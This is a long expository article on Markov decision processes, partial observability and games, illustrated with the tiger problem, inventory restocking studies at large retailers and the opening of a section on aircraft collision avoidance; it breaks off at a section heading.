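# Markov decision processes, partial observability and games as models of real decisions

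## The models and what each one assumes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a series of decisions in a partly random world. At each step the agent sees the world's current state, picks an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The model came out of operations research in the 1950s. Ronald Howard devised one of the standard ways of solving MDPs while working out who should get the Sears catalogue. Most of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward, is now based on MDPs.

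A Markov decision process (MDP) is simple because it assumes that the agent can see everything that matters and that nobody else chooses their behaviour based on the agent's. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) allows for things the agent cannot see. Game-theoretic models add other players with their own aims. Plenty of real decisions involve both hidden facts and other players, but people still model them as MDPs, often successfully, because the richer models take far more computation to solve and require the modeller to know more. Whether an MDP is good enough depends on exactly what it leaves out, so the definitions come first.

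### An agent that sees the state

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the two single-agent models in the form that AI researchers still use. An MDP has five ingredients:

- a set S of states and a set A of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
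- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value.

One can read γ as impatience or as the chance that the process continues at each step. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for any information the agent might have. In an MDP the agent knows the state, so a policy is a table from states to actions.

The *Markov property* is the condition that, given the present state and action, earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. Whether it holds depends more on how the state is described than on the world itself. Predicting where a thrown ball will be a moment later requires its velocity as well as its position, so a state that records only position lacks the property. If history still matters, the analyst has usually left something out of the state.

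Write V(s) for the most that the agent can expect to earn from state s onwards. The Bellman equation ties these values together:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ], summing over the next states s′.

The value of a state is the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action offers. If the discount factor γ is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution, and the policy that takes the maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting point. Value iteration finds the solution by starting with V = 0 everywhere, computing the right-hand side of the equation, using the results as the new V, and repeating until the values settle. If the last pass changed every value by less than ε, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by less than 2εγ/(1 − γ) in any state.

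The method assumes that each action has a definite value in each state, regardless of what the agent did before or would have done in states it never reaches. This assumption justifies reasoning backwards from the future to the present, but it fails in games.

### Hidden states and beliefs

A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state. After each action a, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o), which depends on the action and the resulting state s′. Acting on the latest observation alone works poorly, because a robot would then behave identically in every corridor that looks the same. Acting on the most probable state is often better but still not enough, because it ignores how uncertain the agent is, and a very uncertain agent may do best to stop and gather information, for example by reading signs.

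What the agent needs is its *belief state*, the probability distribution over hidden states given all it has seen and done. Bayes' rule turns an old belief b into a new one, b′, after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b), summing over the old states s.

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation is taken into account, the factor O weights each state by how likely the observation would be there, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a row of four squares. The third is a goal that the agent would recognise, and the others look alike. A move east works nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent west. Not seeing the goal is also evidence of where the agent is. If the agent starts with a one-third probability on each of the other squares, moves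 east and does not see the goal, it should put 10% on the first square and 45% each on the second and fourth. After another move east without seeing the goal, the figures are 10%, 16% and 74%.

Every POMDP is an MDP whose states are beliefs, because expected rewards and transitions depend only on the current belief and the action. The expected reward is Σ b(s) R(s, a). The belief and action also determine the probability of each observation, and the observation then determines the next belief through the formula above. Two agents with different pasts but the same belief therefore face the same probabilities for everything that can follow, and the Bellman equation applies with b in place of s. The agent does not earn rewards for believing that things are going well, provided that its belief comes from a correct model, because states to which it assigns 70% probability then occur 70% of the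 time.

Even two hidden states produce a continuum of beliefs, but over a finite number of steps the best attainable value still has a simple shape. The value of any fixed plan is linear in the belief, so the best value is the upper edge of a set of straight lines (or planes, with more states). This edge dips in the middle, where the agent is unsure, and rises towards the ends, where the agent knows what to do.

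Warren Powell, an operations researcher long at Princeton, thinks the usual account of MDPs is too narrow. In *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020), he defines the state as everything the decision maker needs to compute rewards, constraints and what happens next, including beliefs about quantities it cannot observe. Under this definition, any properly modelled sequence of decisions is Markovian, and the textbook MDP, with its list of physical states and its transition matrix, is a special case. The argument above supports this view, and his advice is sound for anyone inclined to leave out an uncertainty because it does not look like a state. Partially observable problems still deserve a separate name because they are harder to solve. Powell also distinguishes the environment, which runs on the true parameters, from the controller, which has only a model of them. If that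 model is wrong, the controller's belief is still Markovian but may be useless.

### The tiger problem

In the field's standard toy example, an agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent may also listen, which gives a reward of −1 each time and a report of the tiger's side that is correct with probability 85%. Here, rewards are not discounted, and the game ends when the agent opens a door, as it also does in a variant that *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs* (2023) uses.

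If the agent could see the tiger, the problem would be an MDP with a simple solution, which is to open the other door and collect the reward of 10. When the tiger is hidden and both sides are equally likely, one report raises the probability that the tiger is on the reported side from 50% to 85%. Opening the other door then has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A report of "left" and a report of "right" cancel out, so the belief depends only on the lead, the number by which reports of one side exceed reports of the other. With a lead of d, the odds that the tiger is on the side with more reports are (0.85/0.15)^d, or about 5.67^d, to 1.

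The lead can therefore serve as the state, and a continuum of beliefs shrinks to a handful. At a lead of three the agent should open the door, since another report costs 1 and even certainty would add only 0.6. For smaller leads the Bellman equation gives

V(2) = −1 + 0.829 × 9.4 + 0.171 × V(1)

V(1) = −1 + 0.745 × V(2) + 0.255 × V(0)

V(0) = −1 + V(1)

where the weights are the chances that the next report raises or lowers the lead. Solving the three equations fills in the table.

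| Lead | Belief in the leading side | Value of opening now | Value of listening again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 8.6 |

So the best policy is to listen until one side leads by three. That takes 4.24 reports on average, and subtracting 4.24 from 9.4 gives the 5.2 in the top row. The agent loses nearly half the prize because it can't see the tiger.

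In the original version, the tiger goes back behind a random door each time the agent opens one, and play continues, with later rewards discounted. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best rule in this version is to stop listening at a lead of two. The difference arises because listening longer delays the next round. If opening a door counts as a step, stopping at two earns about 1.08 per step and stopping at three about 0.98. When they lowered the accuracy of listening to 65%, the required lead rose to five.

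A popular shortcut for POMDPs is to solve the problem separately for each hidden state, as if the agent could see it, and average the answers over the belief. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) shows how this fails in a tiger problem with perfect hearing, where listening first is worth 99 and opening a door at once is worth 50. The shortcut values opening a door at once at 100, because it uses the value of the correct door for each position of the tiger. An agent that relies on this shortcut will never give up reward to gain information, because the calculation treats the hidden state as already known.

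Some language-model agents make a similar mistake for a different reason. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) tested one agent that reacted directly to the reports and another that kept a running account of its belief in words. In all forty of its episodes, each agent opened a door on the first turn, based on a single report, and each found the safe door 32 times. At these stakes, that success rate loses on average. Keeping the belief in words made no difference, and the policy built up evidence before acting only with an explicitly computed probability.

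### Adding another player

The results so far depend heavily on the even prior. Suppose instead that past records show the tiger on the left 99% of the time. Opening the right-hand door at once then has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and no plan that begins with listening reaches 8.7. If chance places the tiger, and the records are a fair guide to the odds, it is best to open the right-hand door without listening.

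Suppose the doors, the payoffs and the accuracy of the reports stay the same, but an opponent who wants the agent to lose and knows how it decides now places the tiger. The opponent puts the tiger on the right, and the policy that was worth 8.9 loses 100.

Game theory supplies the models for this. A *Markov game*, or stochastic game, is an MDP with several agents, whose joint actions determine the rewards and the next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953. In an *imperfect-information game*, some players know things that others do not. Game theorists usually draw it as a tree, with a branch for every possible move and chance event. An *information set* is the set of all situations that a player cannot tell apart when it must act. "Tiger on the left, one report of left" and "tiger on the right, one report of left" are in the same information set, so the agent has to do the same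 thing in both. A policy in a game is called a *strategy*.

A *mixed strategy* chooses between actions at random with set probabilities. An agent alone in an MDP or a POMDP never needs one, as long as it remembers what it has seen, because it can always take the best action, or any of the best if several are equally good. Against an opponent who knows the policy, choosing at random can help a lot. Suppose the agent can't listen and must open a door, and the opponent decides where to put the tiger. If the agent always opens the same door, the opponent puts the tiger behind it and the agent loses 100. If the agent tosses a coin to choose, it loses 45 on average wherever the tiger is.

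A *best response* is the policy that earns most against given, fixed policies of the others, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. With listening restored, the tiger game has an equilibrium in which the opponent tosses a fair coin to place the tiger and the agent listens until one side leads by three. The table shows that no policy earns more than 5.2 against a fair coin. The listening policy treats left and right alike, so it earns 5.2 wherever the tiger is, and the opponent cannot gain by abandoning the coin. The game is also *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so the agent's expected earnings are at least 5.2 against any opponent, including one who has read its policy.

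A strategy's *exploitability* is how much worse it does than equilibrium play against an opponent who knows it and responds as well as possible. Opening the right door at once has an exploitability of about 105, because the agent's payoff can fall from the equilibrium value of 5.2 to −100. The opponent's strategy of choosing the left 99% of the time has an exploitability of 3.7, because an agent that knew of it could get 8.9 instead of 5.2.

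An agent that listens therefore scores 3.7 lower if the records are honest and 105 higher if they are bait. Of the two policies, listening is better when the chance of facing a knowing opponent exceeds about 3.4%. The threshold is this low because the stakes are lopsided, and it would be much higher in a game with a small penalty for a wrong guess.

In *general-sum* games the players may gain or lose together, and an equilibrium guarantees much less. A game may have several equilibria with quite different payoffs, and a player who follows one while the others follow another can do badly even if no one is trying to harm it.

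### When other players can count as part of the environment

If the other players' strategies are fixed, an agent can treat those players as part of the environment and model the problem as a POMDP instead of a game. This is true even if the agent does not know the strategies, and even if the strategies react to its moves.

The proof consists in choosing a large enough state. Let each opponent follow a rule σ that gives the probabilities of its actions for each private history h, where h is everything that the opponent has seen and done so far. Define the enlarged state x = (s, h, σ), made up of the state of the world, the opponents' histories and the rules they follow. From x and the agent's action a one can work out the probability of whatever comes next:

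1. The rules σ, applied to the histories h, give the probabilities of the opponents' actions.
2. Those actions, together with s and a, give the probabilities of the next state, the rewards and what each player observes.
3. The opponents' new actions and observations extend h, and σ stays as it was.

These steps don't depend on any earlier x, or on what the agent would do in some other situation, so x has the Markov property. The model is a POMDP because the agent cannot see h or σ, and perhaps not all of s. The agent's initial belief includes its opinion about σ. If the agent knows the rules, and they depend only on a state it can see, then h and σ are unnecessary and the model reduces to an ordinary MDP.

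Learning about an opponent thus means updating a belief. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) uses the same method for an agent that does not know the parameters of its own MDP, adding the unknown parameter to the state and computing its posterior distribution. Roboticists do much the same with physical adversaries. In the Tag problem, which *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes, a robot hunts a moving opponent whose location is part of the state. The opponent reacts to the robot by running away, but it follows a fixed rule, so the problem is an ordinary POMDP.

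The proof fails when σ depends on the agent's policy, as it does if the opponent chooses σ after studying that policy or can work out what it must be. The probability of the next state, given x and a, then depends on what the agent would do elsewhere, including in situations that never come up, so there is no fixed table of transition probabilities to use in the Bellman equation. Against such an opponent, opening the right door is worth 10 or −100 depending on how often the agent's whole policy leads it to that door, just as the value of a bet in poker depends on the strategy it belongs to.

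This distinction is less sharp in practice. An opponent that adapts to what it has seen by a definite learning rule is still following a fixed σ with a long memory, so the reduction still works. In principle, the agent could plan around the opponent's learning or even steer it. But then the state has to include the whole history of play, and the agent's prior has to include the learning rule the opponent uses. If the prior omits that rule, Bayesian updating may make the agent increasingly confident in a wrong account of its opponent. The best argument for an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game is that it needs no prior about the opponent, although it forgoes the 3.7 that the agent could gain when the opponent is only acting from habit.

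Mean field games, which model large crowds, fall somewhere in between. Each player responds to the overall distribution of the other players rather than to individual rivals. In *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, Laurière (2026) builds these models up from MDPs and applies them to traffic routing, crowd motion and epidemics. One driver's choice of route hardly changes the traffic, so each driver can solve an MDP that takes the traffic as given. In equilibrium, the drivers' combined choices produce that same traffic. This equilibrium is only approximate when the number of players is finite, and the approximation suits games with many players who each have little effect on the whole.

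### Beliefs about beliefs

In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005), Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi present the *interactive POMDP*, which keeps the single agent's point of view but puts models of the other agents into the hidden state instead of treating them as passive parts of the environment. Such a model may be just a rule of behaviour, like σ above, or it may describe a rational agent with its own rewards, observations and belief. In their two-agent tiger problem, each agent hears growls and also creaks, which hint that the other has just opened a door, so each has reason to consider what the other has heard.

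This leads to an infinite regress, because the other agent's belief is also about a state that contains models of agents, including a model of the first agent and its belief about the second. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi end the regress at a finite depth. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the actions of others as noise. An agent at level 1 models the others as level 0 agents, and agents at each higher level reason about agents at the levels below.

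The tiger game shows both the appeal and the weakness of reasoning in levels. A level-0 opponent puts the tiger on the left out of habit, so a level-1 agent opens the right door. A level-2 opponent foresees that and puts the tiger on the right, so a level-3 agent opens the left door. Each player is rational given its beliefs, but the agent's payoff jumps between 10 and −100 depending on who is one step ahead, and adding more levels never settles it. Uncertainty about the opponent's level helps, because an agent that cannot tell whether it faces the level-0 or the level-2 opponent is back to something like an even prior, and so it listens.

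Nash equilibrium removes the regress by requiring all players' expectations to be correct at once. This is a strong assumption for players who have never met. Interactive POMDPs don't require it, but they take a lot of computation. With M candidate models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of M^l POMDPs.

### Uncertain probabilities as an opponent

A POMDP also assumes that the probabilities are known. Suppose the agent trusts the 85% figure and waits for a lead of three, but the reports are right only 65% of the time. It will lose about 12 on average instead of gaining the expected 5. In a *robust* POMDP, each uncertain probability is replaced with a set of possible values, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst case.

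Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, prove that this is a zero-sum game against an imaginary player, "nature", who picks probabilities from the permitted sets to minimise the agent's reward. The game against the person who places the tiger is one example. An agent that knows nothing about the prior and wants the best guarantee over all possible priors faces the same problem as an agent whose enemy places the tiger, and should adopt the same listening policy.

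Bovy and colleagues show that the game always has a Nash equilibrium over a finite horizon, so a best robust policy exists. They also show that this policy can depend on details an analyst might never think to specify. For example, a dented blade gives a delivery drone an unknown but constant chance of drifting off course, while wind can change that chance from one moment to the next. Whether the chance is constant or changing does not affect the best guarantee in an MDP with independent uncertainty for each state and action. It can affect the guarantee in a POMDP, because nature may adjust its later choices to what has already happened. In one small example, the agent can secure 66⅔ if nature must commit at the start, but only 65½ if nature may choose again each time.

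The order of play can matter far more. In another of their examples, nature sets a probability, which the agent wants to be high if it takes one action and low if it takes the other. If nature sees the agent's action before choosing, the agent gets 30. If nature has to choose first, the agent picks between its actions at random and gets 150. A modeller who gives only the limits on the probability has not yet said which of those problems to solve. The weather is also not an opponent, so a guarantee against the worst case in a very wide set may sacrifice more reward than it is worth.

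### What each model costs to solve

The main results on worst-case difficulty look like this.

| Problem | Size measured by | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | states and actions | polynomial |
| POMDP with a finite horizon | states, actions, observations and steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Team with separate observations, finite horizon | the same, for all members | NEXP-complete |
| Two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall | the whole game tree | polynomial |
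| One equilibrium of a general-sum game | the table of payoffs | PPAD-complete |

MDPs are among the easier models to solve because they can be written as linear programmes, which maximise a linear quantity under linear constraints. Until recently, the number of arithmetic steps in the known general methods for linear programmes grew with the number of digits in the data. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps does not depend on the number of digits. This resolved what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts as one of the two big open problems in optimization. Yinyu Ye had already proved a strongly polynomial bound for discounted MDPs with a fixed discount factor, and the new algorithm implies one for every discount factor.

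Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The tiger problem illustrates the difficulty. In the version where play continues, a four-step plan must name an action for now and another for each possible sequence of observations. That is fifteen choices with three options each, or more than 14 million plans, and a fifth step raises the total to over 600 trillion. Good algorithms discard most of these early, but no known method avoids this growth in every case. With an unlimited horizon, whether any policy reaches a given value is undecidable in general.

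Planning for a team is harder still. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that the problem is NEXP-complete even with two partners who share a reward but cannot share what they know, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

The entry for zero-sum games is polynomial in the size of the game tree. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel showed in the 1990s that a linear programme of about that size finds an equilibrium, as long as both players have *perfect recall*, meaning they never forget what they once knew or did. But the tree spells out every sequence of moves and chance events, so it can be exponentially larger than the rules that generate it. A POMDP written out as a full tree could also be solved in time polynomial in the size of that tree. The result is very useful in practice for games whose tree fits in a computer, but larger games require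 shrinking the tree or searching only part of it.

A zero-sum Markov game needs no such tree when the players take turns and nothing is hidden. The theory of these games has moved fast. In July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) improved a bound that lay between polynomial and exponential. By the end of November, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) listed a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among the month's results.

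Researchers have made no comparable progress on general-sum games. In the 2000s, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two-player games. Every problem in that class has a solution, but the general method for finding it follows a path that may be exponentially long. Even if a player finds an equilibrium, the other players may be following a different one.

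## Restocking a warehouse: a case where an MDP is enough

A business that sells goods from stock has to keep deciding how many more to order. If it orders too few, it turns customers away, and if it orders too many, it pays to store goods that nobody is buying. Operations researchers have modelled this problem as an MDP since the 1950s, and few real decisions fit the model so well.

The state is the stock on hand and the size and arrival date of each order on its way. The action is the size of the next order. Customer demand is random, the business sells as many units as it can, and the rest carries over to the next day. The reward is sales revenue minus the cost of the goods, a holding cost for each unit left over and a shortage cost for each unit of unmet demand. The state includes orders on their way because a manager who counted only the stock on hand would order again every day to fill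 the same gap. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, note that players of the Beer Distribution Game, a simulated supply chain, tend to make this mistake.

### From one period to many

Suppose a product costs 4 and sells for 10, but fetches only 2 if it is unsold at the end of the day. An extra unit gains 6 if it sells and loses 2 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering as long as 6 times the chance of selling it exceeds 2 times the chance of not selling it. The seller should therefore keep adding units until the stock covers all demand with probability 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. If demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, the best stock is 75, which earns 228 on average. Stocking 50, roughly the average demand, earns 202, and stocking 100 earns 204.

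Over many periods, leftover units keep their value and the best policy can still be simple. Suppose that customers will wait for goods that are out of stock, demand follows the same distribution in every period, the supplier always delivers after a fixed delay, the price never changes and there is no fixed charge for placing an order. The best policy is then to order enough each period to bring stock on hand and on order up to a fixed level S, so each order replaces what customers have taken since the last one.

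The level has to cover demand until the next order can arrive. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, give the usual formula for normally distributed demand:

S = μ(R + L) + zσ√(R + L)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of daily demand, R is the number of days between orders and L is the delivery time in days. The number z is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability b/(b + h), where b is the shortage cost and h the holding cost. A shop sells an average of 20 units a day with a standard deviation of 8, orders every four days and waits five days for delivery. If b/(b + h) is 75%, the formula gives 180 + 0.67 × 8 × 3, or about 196 units.

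If every order carries a fixed cost, such as a delivery charge, small orders are wasteful. Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that the best policy is then to wait until stock falls to a lower level s and order up to S, which is called an (s, S) policy. Suppose the one-period seller pays a charge of 25 per order. Topping up from 50 units to 75 raises expected profit by 26 before the charge, and topping up from 51 raises it by 24, so the seller should order only when holding 50 units or fewer.

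These rules stop being optimal when customers won't wait for stock. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys suggesting that only 15% to 23% of shoppers will wait. The best order then depends on when each delivery will arrive, not just on the total of stock and orders, because 50 units arriving tomorrow can prevent a shortage that 50 units arriving next week cannot. The state must therefore list each delivery separately. With seven entries of up to 100 units each, there are more than 100 trillion states, far too many for value iteration.

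### Replaying the past

Retailers can find good policies because their orders change their stock but not how many people want the product. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, study problems whose state has two parts. *Exogenous inputs*, such as demand, don't depend on the agent's actions. The rest of the state, such as the stock, follows from the actions and the inputs by a known rule. The agent is therefore uncertain only about future inputs.

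A record of past demand shows how any policy would have done, including policies nobody tried. Suppose customers wanted 60, 90 and 30 units on three successive days. Orders arrive overnight, each sale earns a margin of 6, and each unit left at the end of a day costs 1. Ordering up to 75 sells 165 units, incurs 60 in holding costs and earns 930. Ordering up to 100 sells 180 units, incurs 120 in holding costs and earns 960. Most MDPs do not allow this kind of comparison. A patient's record, for instance, does not show what another treatment would have done.

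Madeka and colleagues proved how much this helps. If N products have independent histories, then with probability 1 − δ the replayed average returns of all K candidate policies are within √(ln(2K/δ)/2N) of their true values, measured as a fraction of the widest possible range of total reward. With 80,000 products, the error at 95% confidence is about 1% of that range for a million policies and only 1.2% for a billion. In a general MDP with two actions and T steps, the data required can grow in proportion to the number of policies or to 2^T, whichever is smaller. The independence assumption is optimistic, though, because a holiday or a recession moves demand for many products at once.

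An agent in a general MDP also has to explore by trying actions that look inferior to find out what they do. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that exploration is unnecessary when the inputs are exogenous and the agent sees them. The paper's algorithm estimates the demand process from past observations and acts as if the estimate were correct. Its total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero, and the bound does not depend on the number of stock levels or order sizes. The result fails if the agent does not know how its actions affect the stock or the reward.

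Sinclair and colleagues use past inputs in a method they call *hindsight learning*. For each past sequence of inputs, a planner calculates the most the agent could have earned after each action if it had known the rest of the sequence. The method averages these amounts over many sequences to score each action, then trains a policy on the scores. This assumption of foresight fails in the tiger problem, because it makes listening seem worthless. It does less harm here, because the agent learns the inputs whatever it does, so it never has to act to get information. The scores are still too optimistic, and in some problems the resulting policy's losses grow in proportion to the number of steps.

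Sinclair and colleagues tried the method on assigning virtual machines to servers, another problem where decisions don't affect demand. In simulations with real requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, it kept 4.3 fewer servers running, out of 80, than a standard packing rule. Perfect foresight would have saved about 5 servers, while ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the rule.

### Results in the field

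Madeka and colleagues trained a neural network for Amazon on two years of weekly records. Because the stock follows a known formula, they could write the total reward of a replay as a function of the network's parameters and use its gradient to improve them. On 19 later weeks, the network earned 79% of what perfect foresight would have earned, against 65% for a standard order-up-to rule. That rule reached 74% with a simple adjustment for delivery times, so most of the gain did not require a neural network. Amazon then randomly assigned 10,000 products to the network or to its existing system for 26 weeks. The network held 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue.

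Alibaba has gone furthest, using a single learned policy since October 2025 to restock everything it sells directly on its Tmall platform, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) attribute the policy's success to the use of classical theory inside the network. The network produces a target stock level, and a fixed formula subtracts the stock on hand and on order to give the order. The network also builds the target from recent and forecast demand. In a test on past data, the same learning algorithm without these two features left products out of stock on 10% more of all days.

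In a pilot in July 2024, the policy cut the average time a unit spent in stock by 9.5 days relative to other products. But Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and some of these might have improved anyway. The April 2025 rollout gives a better estimate of the policy's effect. Alibaba replayed its old algorithms under that month's conditions and found that the new policy had shortened the time in stock by one day for imported goods and two days for domestic ones, with no detectable difference in stockouts. The company estimates that this saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

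JD.com tested a different system on 331 snack products in September 2025. Zhao and colleagues first trained a network to imitate the orders of an optimisation model, then refined it with reinforcement learning. Managers chose the products, so the researchers compared them with similar products that stayed on the old system. The new system's products spent 5.3 fewer days in stock and were available 2.3% more often. Adjusting for how the two groups had differed a year earlier reduced the gains to 4.1 days and 0.5%. The adjusted figures deserve more weight because the products were not assigned at random. In an earlier test on past data, the researchers gave the textbook order-up-to rule the same forecasts and a suitable demand distribution. The rule cost only 3% more than the new system and less than JD.com's existing one.

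A good model of demand may matter more than the method of solving the MDP. In the benchmark *gym-invmgmt* (2026), a planner that optimised over many demand scenarios earned 94.9% of what it could have earned with perfect foresight. The learned policies earned only 73% to 75%, but chose their orders much faster.

### Demand that the records hide

Replay requires a record of past demand, but shops usually record sales, which cannot exceed the stock. Statisticians call such data *censored*. In the three-day example, a shop that had stocked 75 units a day would have recorded sales of 60, 75 and 30. When those sales are replayed as demand, ordering up to 100 appears to earn 855 instead of 960, and the shop would wrongly stay at 75.

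The mistake can perpetuate itself. Suppose the one-period seller, facing demand anywhere from 1 to 100, starts by stocking 50. The stock runs out on 51% of days, and recorded sales on each of those days are 50. The level that covers recorded sales 75% of the time is therefore 50, so the seller stocks 50 again and keeps earning 202 a day instead of 228.

Hidden demand turns the problem into a POMDP. Extra stock now also reveals demand that an empty shelf would hide, much as listening gives information about the tiger's location in the tiger problem. The proof that exploration is unnecessary no longer applies. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) notes that many retailers still choose a policy from old sales data and stick to it without trying to learn more.

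Large online retailers mostly correct their demand records for lost sales and keep using an MDP. Amazon counts how many people viewed a product's page while it was out of stock and multiplies by the usual purchase rate. If 5% of viewers normally buy and 200 people saw the page during a stockout, the corrected demand includes 10 lost sales. Alibaba extrapolates from the time of day the product ran out. For sellers who don't know when their shelves were empty, *InvEvolve* (2026) flags days on which sales were suspiciously low for a product that had been selling well. The policies that Amazon and Alibaba trained on corrected records did well in the field, which suggests the corrections were good enough.

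*Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) points out that when demand depends on earlier demand, filling in a missing value with a single estimate does not restore the Markov property, because what happens next depends on the whole distribution of what the missing value might have been. That distribution is a belief state. Another option is to fit a demand model directly to the censored record, as *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (2026) does. For each sold-out day, it scores the model by the probability the model gave to demand at least as high as the stock.

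Sometimes no repair is possible. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) describes an item for which demand is either zero or one. The log shows no demand on 20% of days, demand for one unit on another 20%, and an empty shelf on the remaining 60%. The manager may have stocked the item according to forecasts that nobody wrote down, so demand on the empty-shelf days could have been quite different. If the odds of no demand on those days may be up to 11 times higher or lower than on the other days, the overall chance of no demand could be anything from 25% to 75%. Suppose an order costs 0.30, a leftover unit 0.20 and a missed sale 0.80. Stocking the item is then better by 0.25 if the chance of no demand is 25%, and worse by 0.25 if it is 75%. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range, but records from days with more stock could. Until those are available, Chen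 and colleagues recommend the policy whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

### Buyers who expect a shortage

Shoppers do not study a warehouse's ordering policy, but a manufacturer's customers are often businesses that anticipate how it will respond to them. Lee and colleagues analyse a manufacturer that divides its goods in proportion to orders when it runs short. Suppose that two shops face the costs and demand of the one-period example, so each wants 75 units, but the manufacturer has only 100. If both order 75, each gets 50. If one orders 150 instead, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. However, a shop that orders more than it wants risks receiving the full order if supply turns out to be plentiful.

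Lee and colleagues prove that in the Nash equilibrium of this *rationing game* each shop orders at least as much as it would with unlimited supply, and strictly more under mild conditions. In the example, if there is a 50% chance that the manufacturer has only 100 units and it otherwise has plenty, each shop orders about 83. If the chance of a shortage is 90%, each orders 225, more than twice the highest possible demand. The shops gain nothing from the larger orders, since each still gets 50 in a shortage and both end up with too much stock when there is no shortage.

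A manufacturer that treated these orders as exogenous demand would conclude, in the second case, that the two shops wanted 450 units when they wanted 150. It also could not evaluate a new rule for dividing its goods by replaying past orders, because the shops would order differently under that rule.

Inflated orders contribute to the *bullwhip effect*, in which orders tend to vary more than sales, and more so with each step away from the consumer. Procter & Gamble saw it in distributors' orders for nappies, and Hewlett-Packard in resellers' orders for printers. Lee and colleagues identify three other causes: updating forecasts, placing orders in batches and stocking up when prices are low. None of these requires a game, and each business may be solving its own MDP correctly. If half of any departure from average demand persists into the next period, and a retailer adjusts its forecasts accordingly,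 their formula gives its orders 1.75 times the variance of its sales when goods arrive at once and 2.9 times when delivery takes four periods. The supplier's problem here is hidden information, and it can ask to see the retailer's sales.

Lee and colleagues report remedies for the rationing game that change the rules so that buyers no longer gain by exaggerating their orders. General Motors allocated scarce cars according to dealers' past sales instead of their current orders, although this gives dealers a reason to push sales before an expected shortage. Manufacturers can also share their production and stock figures, which prevents panic over imaginary shortages, though buyers still compete when a shortage is real. Some contracts limited how far a buyer could revise its orders. In a common version, the buyer sent a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, could change it by up to 30% four weeks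 later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then had to buy the final amount.

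## Avoiding mid-air collisions: hidden state, with the other aircraft treated as chance

A shop can treat its customers as a source of random demand because they ignore its ordering policy. Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems treat the other aircraft's pilot in much the same way, although that pilot is also deciding where to fly. Their systems must also rely on noisy measurements of the other aircraft's position. Strictly, the problem is a POMDP with a second decision maker, but the newest system, ACAS X, uses a table of values for an ordinary MDP.

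Regulators worldwide require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry its predecessor, TCAS II, which locates nearby aircraft through radio replies from their transponders. TCAS II first gives a *traffic advisory*, a warning to look out for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Real collisions are too rare to show which of two systems is safer. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet airliners at one per 100 million flight hours. Researchers therefore simulate encounters and count *near collisions*, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

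### From written rules to a table

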